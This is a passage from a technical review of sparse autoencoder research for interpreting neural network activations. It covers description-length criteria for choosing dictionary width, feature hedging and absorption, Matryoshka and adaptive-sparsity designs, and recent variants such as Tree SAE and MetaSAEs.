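where $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of an active latent and $D$ is the width, so that $\log_2 D$ bits identify the latent. For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and $B = 7$, this gives $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the raw activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376. The comparison somewhat flatters the SAE, which recovers only 93 percent of the variance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out.

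Their other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible activation, so L0 is 1. They count every possible sequence of 128 tokens and get 13,993 bits, but they seem to multiply two numbers that the bound adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405.

The real obstacle to such a dictionary is its own description length, which the bound omits. Only activations that occur in the data need a latent, so with 500 million tokens, identifying the active one takes just 29 bits. This would be an excellent code according to the bound, but the receiver also needs the dictionary, which would be as large as the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out because the number of bits it adds per token approaches zero as the dataset grows, which is true only if the dictionary doesn't grow too.

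Unlike the code for image patches, the bound also omits the reconstruction error, so it can compare only SAEs with equal error. Otherwise an SAE with no active latents would have the shortest code. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore first fix an error tolerance and train several SAEs that meet it. They then round the latent activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows, calculate the bits from how often each rounded value occurs, and choose the SAE with the shortest code.

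Even at equal error, the bound allows very wide dictionaries. In the GPT-2 example, halving L0 shortens the code unless it requires more than 80 billion latents. The limit is much lower when the code length includes the dictionary itself. Ramírez and Sapiro use about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for each number in a dictionary learned from $n$ samples. At that rate, one GPT-2 latent takes about 11,100 bits with 500 million tokens, and halving L0 no longer shortens the total code beyond about 18 million latents. With more tokens, this limit would rise. Description length can therefore suggest a suitable width for a particular dataset, but that width is not an estimate of how many features the language model has.

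### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their procedure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and L0s until each had a mean squared error of about 0.0150. Rounding each active latent to roughly 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

| SAEs | Code length | What the latents look like |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, high L0 | Long, because many strengths need sending | Small fragments of digits, or dense patterns |
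| In between | Shortest | Strokes that several digits share |
| Wide, low L0 | Long, because identifying each active latent takes more bits | Nearly whole digits |

Error alone could not have separated these SAEs, and selecting for low L0 would have favored the ones that had nearly memorized whole digits. Most people would also choose strokes as the parts of a digit, but this is a judgment by eye, since handwriting has no agreed list of true features. The experiment covers only one small image dataset.

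The researchers noticed that description length began to increase at about the width where latents began to die, although they did not test this systematically. If this held generally, one could choose a width by counting dead latents, which takes little compute. It is doubtful that this would work for language models, where latents can also die because of poor training.

### When "A and B" gets its own latent

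A wide SAE can give a combination of two features its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each active with probability $p$, and both are active with probability $q$. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. Another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", at most one of which fires on any input. Both reconstruct every input exactly, but the second has a lower L0, $2p - q$ instead of $2p$.

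Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the code lengths. Coding whether a latent fires takes $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average, so the two dictionaries need

$$2H(p) \quad\text{and}\quad 2H(p-q) + H(q)$$

bits per input. If A and B are independent, the first is shorter. The separate latent for "A and B" shortens the code only once the two are correlated enough, and how much is enough depends heavily on how common they are.

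| How often each feature is active | Correlation at which the third latent starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.017 |

For common features, a combined latent gives a shorter description only if the features are strongly correlated. For two features that are each active on 1 percent of inputs, it does so once they occur together 2.7 times as often as by chance. Most concepts in language are rare, and many pairs of them must occur together at least that often relative to chance. Minimizing description length therefore protects less against combined latents than the example with common features suggests.

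The two dictionaries carry the same information, since either set of latents determines the other. Their code lengths differ only because the code treats each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by what they call independent additivity, the requirement that a person should be able to understand each latent alone and add up the explanations. A code that made full use of the relations between latents would use the same number of bits for both dictionaries, so description length would give no basis for choosing between them.

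### The shortest code can be a blend

The parent and child from the single-latent calculation show how hedging and absorption affect description length. The parent occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with its child on another 10 percent. In the table, every latent fires at a fixed strength, so the code only has to specify which latents fire.

| Latents | Squared error | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
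| Pure parent | 0.100 | 0.97 |
| Parent with 0.25 of the child | 0.075 | 0.97 |
| Pure parent and pure child | 0 | 1.44 |
| "Parent without child" and "parent with child" | 0 | 1.35 |
| Pure parent and pure child, with the child coded only when the parent is active | 0 | 1.30 |

With one latent, the hedged version has lower error than the pure parent for the same number of bits. If the tolerance is 0.08, the hedged latent meets it but the pure parent does not, so the procedure selects the hedged latent over the two-latent dictionaries. If the tolerance is zero, the SAE needs two latents, and with an ordinary code the absorbed pair takes fewer bits than the pure pair. This happens whenever the parent is active on less than half of inputs, because a latent that fires less often then takes fewer bits to code.

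The last row uses a remedy from Ayonrinde and colleagues. Their code sends the child's latent ("bird" in their example) only when the parent's ("animal") is active. This gives the pure pair the shortest description of the three. However, a code that used the fact that the two absorbed latents never fire together would also need 1.30 bits. The remedy works by building the hierarchy into the code, so someone has to know or learn which latents are parents and which are children.

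Mencattini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using L0 instead of bits. In their setup, concepts are perpendicular and have strength 1. If each latent represents exactly one concept, the squared error plus L0 always equals the average number of active concepts, because leaving out an active concept adds 1 to the error and subtracts 1 from L0. A latent that combines two concepts can lower this sum because it reconstructs both with one activation. In their smallest example, with three concepts and two latents that can both fire, replacing a pure latent for $j$ with an even mixture of $i$ and $j$ lowers the error if $j$ occurs with $i$ more often than without it.

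They conclude that joint occurrence causes blending and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. But their SAEs have no biases, and each latent can contain only all of a concept or none of it. If the SAE has a decoder bias and its latents can include part of a concept, the best amount of the second feature depends on the correlation, as in the single-latent formula.

### Tests on real networks

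No published study appears to have chosen the width and L0 of a language model's SAE by description length and then checked its latents for blending. The closest test is on DINOv3, a vision model. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used description length to compare SAEs against dictionaries made of blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on together. A block can represent a concept that varies in several ways, such as a curve's orientation.

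Unlike the simple bound, their code includes the bits needed to describe the remaining error and the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits spread over all the data. They also chose how much error to tolerate by its effect on the model. Degrading the activations until they kept 80 percent of their variance hardly affected image classification, but depth estimation needed about 90 percent.

At the 80 percent level, blocks gave a shorter code than single directions at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions were best. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to identify the active directions. With 32,768 directions, specifying which 64 are active takes about 664 bits, but only about 164 if they come in 16 blocks of four. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks still used only about three on average, so the advantage of small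 blocks was not just an effect of the code.

They also tested recovery on synthetic data containing circles, spheres and similar shapes. The block methods explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. The methods with the shorter code therefore also had the better recovery, though the synthetic data was generated according to the assumption behind the blocks. The study supports using description length to choose the kind of dictionary. They did not use it to find the right number of latents, and they did not look for hedging.

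A short code is also not necessarily readable to people. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) compressed activations from GPT-2 Small to 150 bits per token without making next-token prediction worse.

The compressor in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) only had to preserve the model's predictions, and it worked at a different layer from the 1,405-bit SAE, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to show that a short description cannot be the only requirement for a code. Description length is useful for choosing among codes that already have a readable form, such as sums of a few directions.

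*SynthSAEBench* would let us test the criterion directly, because its features are known. One could train SAEs of many widths to the same error, calculate their code lengths, and check whether the SAE with the shortest code also has the best F1 or MCC.

### Extra latents on a few curved features

Even if missing latents cause hedging, making the SAE as wide as possible could fail as a solution, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows. Some features may be multi-dimensional, with activations that lie on a curve or surface (a manifold). An SAE can keep lowering its loss on such a feature by dividing the manifold into ever smaller pieces, with a latent for each. In one of the paper's experiments, SAEs trained on points from a circle used dozens of latents.

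Their model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features so as to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. A one-dimensional feature of fixed strength needs only one latent, so if all features were like that, $N$ latents would cover the $N$ most common ones.

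Suppose that frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents yield five times as many features.

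A single curved feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and $\alpha$ was 0.5, an SAE with 100 million latents represented just 3 million features. The three-millionth feature occurs once for every five billion occurrences of the most common one, so giving the common feature another latent lowers the loss more than representing the next rare feature. Rare features would then have no latents of their own and could still leak into their parents' latents, even in an SAE that seemed wide enough.

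Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in practice. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how quickly firing rates fall with rank in two SAEs on Gemma and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which is the harmless case. Firing rates cannot fall that slowly forever, since they must add up to a finite L0, so the measurement is weak evidence about the rarest features.

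The value of $\beta$ depends on the feature's shape. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. When the strength also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and this levelling off is their best argument against the worry. They also found few near-duplicate latents in the Gemma SAEs. But Fel and colleagues found that SAE latents in the vision model InceptionV1 each covered a narrow range of curve orientations, while one block covered them all. So slicing does seem to occur in a real network, but it is unknown whether it uses up enough latents to crowd out rare features.

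Minimizing description length would not always prevent an SAE from slicing a circle into many latents. If 256 latents are spaced evenly around a circle of fixed radius, 8 bits are enough to identify the one closest to a given point. Sending the point's two coordinates separately, with about the same error, takes around 14 bits. The sliced version needs a larger dictionary, but spread over many millions of tokens, this adds almost nothing to the description length per token.

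### Other ways to choose a width

Bayesian methods start with more atoms than necessary and use a prior that favours leaving most of them unused. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty equal to each atom's largest coefficient on any input, summed over atoms. Reusing an atom on another input at the same strength or less doesn't increase the penalty, so the penalty discourages using additional atoms rather than reusing existing ones. On small image patches, the method used fewer than a tenth of the available atoms and had a reconstruction error of 0.099, compared with 0.112 without the penalty.

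Zhao and colleagues derive a weight of exactly 1 for this penalty, which would leave nothing to tune. The derivation is not convincing, because the limit they take produces a hard cap on the coefficients instead of a penalty. Ramírez and Sapiro objected more generally that Bayesian methods provide no objective way to compare models with different priors. A description length has a similar weakness, since someone has to choose the code.

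*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the same kind of penalty as the length each added atom contributes to the description, and uses it to compress the visual representations of models that process both images and text. This brings the method closer to language models, but the aim is still compression. An atom that blends two features that often occur together can save more description length than it adds.

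One could also choose width by stability, training several SAEs from different random starts and taking the largest width at which most latents reappear. Peng and colleagues' comparison of directions across widths is a similar test. Latents that change from run to run are poor candidates for features of the model, but a stable latent can still be hedged. In the tied SAE with one latent, for example, every successful run would find the same blend of features.

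## Training designs that do not fix one width or one L0

Matryoshka SAEs train dictionaries of several widths at once, and adaptive designs let the number of active latents (L0) vary between inputs.

### Several widths in one dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE has a list $\mathcal{M}$ of nested widths, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. For each width $m$ on the list, it builds a reconstruction $\hat{x}_m$ from the first $m$ latents alone. Training lowers the sum of the errors:

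$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 only to the final one. The early latents must also reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to learn general concepts.

This penalizes absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories, where an ordinary SAE's latent for female words did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the narrowest reconstructions have no "Lily" latent, so their error would rise if the general latent did not fire on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent, and its general latent for female words also fired on "Lily".

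On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance, 70 percent compared with 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, its scores on almost all the benchmarks improved or held steady, while those of other designs often fell. The choice of the largest width therefore matters less. Someone still has to choose the inner widths, although drawing them at random for each batch worked nearly as well as fixing them.

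The drawback is that each inner level hedges like any other narrow SAE. The first level should hedge most because it is the narrowest and holds the latents for the most general features, which have the most child features without latents at that level.

### One parent, three children and an adjustable weight

Chanin and colleagues proposed the balance Matryoshka SAE, which gives each level's loss its own weight $\beta_m$:

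$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\big(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents, for designs that have one. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting every weight except the last to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

They tried it on a toy model with four perpendicular features, a parent and three children. The parent is active on 25 percent of inputs, and each child is active on 15 percent of those inputs. The SAE has four latents, and its only inner level, which has weight $\beta$, contains just the parent's latent. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows how the loss changes a correct dictionary, but not whether training would find one.

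When only the inner loss shaped the parent's latent (equivalent to an infinite $\beta$), the latent's encoder gained positive components of all three children, which is hedging. With $\beta = 0$, the components were negative, which is absorption. At $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was close to perfect.

Least squares shows what the weight does to the decoder. This calculation is not in the paper. Suppose the parent's latent fires with strength 1 whenever the parent is present, and a given child is active on a fraction $c$ of those inputs. Let the parent's decoder contain an amount $\varepsilon$ of that child. In the outer reconstruction, this causes an error of $\varepsilon^2$ only when the child is absent, because the child's own latent can make up the difference when the child is present. In the inner reconstruction, the error is $\varepsilon^2$ when the child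 is absent and $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ when it is present. The weighted total is lowest at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\beta c}{1 - c + \beta}$$

For $c = 0.15$, the parent's decoder contains 0.15 of each child when $\beta$ is infinite, 0.081 when $\beta = 1$, and 0.034 when $\beta = 0.25$. An amount of 0.034 would be hard to see in a plot, which fits the near-perfect result.

One weight cannot suit every family of features, because $\varepsilon$ differs between them. When a child is present, firing the parent's latent slightly more strongly lowers the inner error roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while firing it slightly more weakly lowers the sparsity penalty by about the same amount for every child. A frequent child has a larger $\varepsilon$, so its family tends towards hedging, while a family with a rare child tends towards absorption.

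When Chanin and colleagues changed the children's frequencies to 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, the best single weight they could find by hand was 0.17. At that weight, the parent's latent still hedged the 50 percent child slightly and lost a little to absorption by the 2 percent child. The formula gives decoder components of 0.127 for the 50 percent child and 0.003 for the 2 percent child.

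With more than two levels, the balance also depends on which level is the first to include the child's latent. For a parent in the first level, every level too narrow to include the child's latent acts as an inner level, and the rest act as outer levels. The table shows the ratio of inner to outer weight in a five-level SAE, and the amount of a 15 percent child in the parent's decoder. In the last two columns, each level has 0.75 times the weight of the next wider one.

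| Level that adds the child's latent | Ratio, equal weights | Child in parent's decoder | Ratio, multiplier 0.75 | Child in parent's decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.066 | 0.32 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.096 | 0.74 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.124 | 2.05 | 0.106 |

A single multiplier therefore gives parent-child pairs in the same SAE very different balances. This may help a little, because rare children tend to get their latents in later levels, where the higher ratio counteracts their lean towards absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent but have not tried it.

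### Balancing on Gemma-2-2b

Chanin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2b, with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They set $k$ to 40, used 500 million tokens, and trained ten seeds for each value of the multiplier between neighbouring levels. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

A multiplier of around 0.75 beat both of these on sparse probing, feature splitting (how many latents share one concept) and targeted probe perturbation. In the last test, the experimenter switches off the latents tied to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse. The absorption score was also still good.

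Higher multipliers led to better scores on spurious concept removal, unlike on the other removal test. Spurious concept removal starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always go together. The experimenter then switches off a few latents to remove the unwanted property and measures how much the classifier improves. Chanin and colleagues expected the two tests to agree, since both should measure how well latents isolate concepts, and they could not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that heavier inner levels favour broad concepts, and gender is broader than most of the classes in the other test.

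Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried weighting each level by the number of latents it adds. This did worse than equal weights on absorption and spurious concept removal, and they kept equal weights. With their usual five levels, the rule makes each weight about half the next, which is a multiplier near 0.5. The two studies are compatible because both found that spurious concept removal benefits from more weight on the inner levels, and 0.5 may be too low.

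They also tried stopping the larger reconstructions from influencing the smaller dictionaries, which is equivalent to an infinite $\beta$ in the toy model. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing and spurious concept removal got worse. More hedging in the inner levels would explain this, though nobody measured it.

None of the scores from the multiplier test measures hedging directly, so they do not show that balancing reduced it. The test also used a $k$ of 40, far below the roughly 200 that later sweeps suggested for the same layer, and such a low $k$ could cause mixing at any multiplier.

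In a latent's encoder, making hedging and absorption cancel can be as good as removing both, but this is not true in its decoder. If the net encoder weight on a child feature is zero, the parent's latent responds only to the parent, and it will keep doing so on new data. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged, so it can't offset the hedging there. That hedging shrinks only because the inner loss is given less weight. A balanced latent should therefore be better as a detector than as a steering direction.

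A parent feature in a language model may also have hundreds of child features. The latent's positive components of the common children and negative components of the rare ones could average to zero even though nearly every component is wrong. A score averaged over many words could then look good even though the latent responds too strongly to some children and misses others.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

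*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats sparsity as a budget of $M$ activations to divide among all inputs in a batch. A mutual choice SAE divides this budget by nearly the same rule as BatchTopK, which other researchers developed at the same time.

A feature choice SAE gives each latent a quota. Latent $i$ fires on the $m_i$ inputs in the batch to which it responds most strongly, so an input can have any number of active latents, but no latent can die. Equal quotas worked poorly, because some features are far more common than others. Ayonrinde therefore set the quotas by rank:

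$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For GPT-2 small, he found $\alpha$ of about 1 and $\beta$ of about 6.8 (unrelated to the Matryoshka weights). With these values, 6,144 latents and an average L0 of 50, the most active latent would fire on about 95 percent of inputs and the thousandth on about 0.7 percent.

Both designs reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same sparsity. Feature choice also left no dead latents in SAEs with as many as 34 million, so these SAEs used their full width. But both designs need a total budget, which fixes the average L0. Feature choice also needs the two constants, which come from a search or from the firing rates of an already trained SAE. A latent must miss some occurrences of its feature if its quota is too low, and must fire where the feature is absent if its quota is too high.

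Later methods estimate how many latents should be active for each input. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), a linear probe scores how complex the text is, and a fixed formula converts the score into a $k$ for that input. One training run replaces a separate run for each sparsity level. But someone has to choose the formula, and a text can be complex without its activation containing many features.

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network alongside the SAE to predict $\hat{k}$, the number of latents to activate for each input. For most of training, a smooth version of TopK gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$. This lets the SAE's error train the predictor, which an abrupt cutoff would prevent. Near the end, SoftSAE freezes the predictor and switches to ordinary TopK, because the SAE could otherwise store information in latents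 with tiny weights.

Without some limit, the predictor would learn to activate as many latents as it could. The loss therefore includes the penalty

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\big)$$

where $k$ is a budget for the average and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty begins. Well below the budget it is almost zero, and well above it grows in step with the excess. A person chooses $k$, as well as a maximum for any single input. Stępień and colleagues write that the method "selects the right number of features for each concept", but the most it can do is divide a chosen average among the inputs.

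That division could still reduce the mixing that plain TopK causes on inputs with more than $k$ features, because each input could get exactly as many slots as it has features. But if the average number of slots per input is too low, some inputs must still get fewer slots than they have features, as in the five-feature toy model with BatchTopK.

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of $k$, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Matryoshka SAEs do the same for width, and HierarchicalTopK probably shares their weakness, because training at the lowest values of $k$ rewards blended latents and the higher values use the same dictionary.

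Nobody appears to have tested feature choice, *AdaptiveK* or *SoftSAE* for feature mixing on data with known features. Most such tests of designs that let sparsity vary have used BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

### Newer designs and what they measured

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent outside the first layer either has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires, or has no such restriction. Training periodically moves dead latents to parents with more error left to explain. The loss is nested, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the early layers must reconstruct the input without the later ones.

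Under this rule, a parent's latent must fire whenever its assigned child fires, although it could fire more weakly there. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and much less than TopK SAEs. Their decoder directions overlapped slightly more than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Their reconstruction was better than that of either design, but many of their latents were dead.

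Cao and colleagues did not measure hedging, and their test of hierarchy may favor it. For each child latent, they train a probe to find the direction of its concept, then check whether the parent and child decoders are both among the five most aligned with that direction. Suppose the probe finds $f_1 + f_2$, because the parent feature $f_1$ is always present when the child feature $f_2$ is. A pure parent decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that direction, while a hedged one, $f_1 + 0.25 f_2$, has 0.86 and is therefore more likely to pass.

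In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) look for latents that remain useful when the SAE is retrained. Each cycle trains a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and picks the smallest set of early latents that accounts for 90 percent of the estimated effect on the model's next-token loss. The next cycle trains a new SAE but keeps those latents' encoder directions frozen. After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived the last two selections.

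New SAEs built around these 197 scored better on absorption and on a test of how well latents separate different attributes of the same thing. Scores for automated descriptions of latents dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. The researchers report no measure of hedging. The frozen directions come from the narrowest level, where hedging should be worst, so freezing them would preserve any blend of features already in the encoder.

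Their search for a suitable L0 is more informative about mixing. In four-cycle trials with an L0 of 20 to 80, few of the selected latents carried over from one cycle to the next, but many did at 160 and 320. At 640, training could collapse. The freezing was the same at every L0, so it cannot explain the difference. These results give some independent support to the estimated L0 of 200 to 250 at this layer, although a latent that survives retraining can still be a blend of features.

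*MetaSAEs* (2026) targets blended latents most directly. It trains a second, much smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first and penalizes the first for directions that the second can assemble from shared parts. The evidence for purer latents is that they fire together less and score better on automated interpretability.

Less joint firing is ambiguous evidence, because correct latents for a parent and child should often fire together. In the earlier example, the parent occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with its child on another 10 percent, so the firing of two correct latents has a correlation of 0.41. If the child's latent fully absorbs the parent's, the correlation becomes −0.22, which is smaller in magnitude, so absorption would count as an improvement. *MetaSAEs* notes that splitting a blended latent could raise or lower total joint firing.

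The penalty also targets directions that several latents share. If a child feature has no latent of its own, its component in the parent's latent may not appear in any other latent, so the second SAE would be unlikely to represent it. *C²R* has the same limit. It discourages an SAE from spreading one feature over several latents, which addresses splitting and absorption but not hedging.
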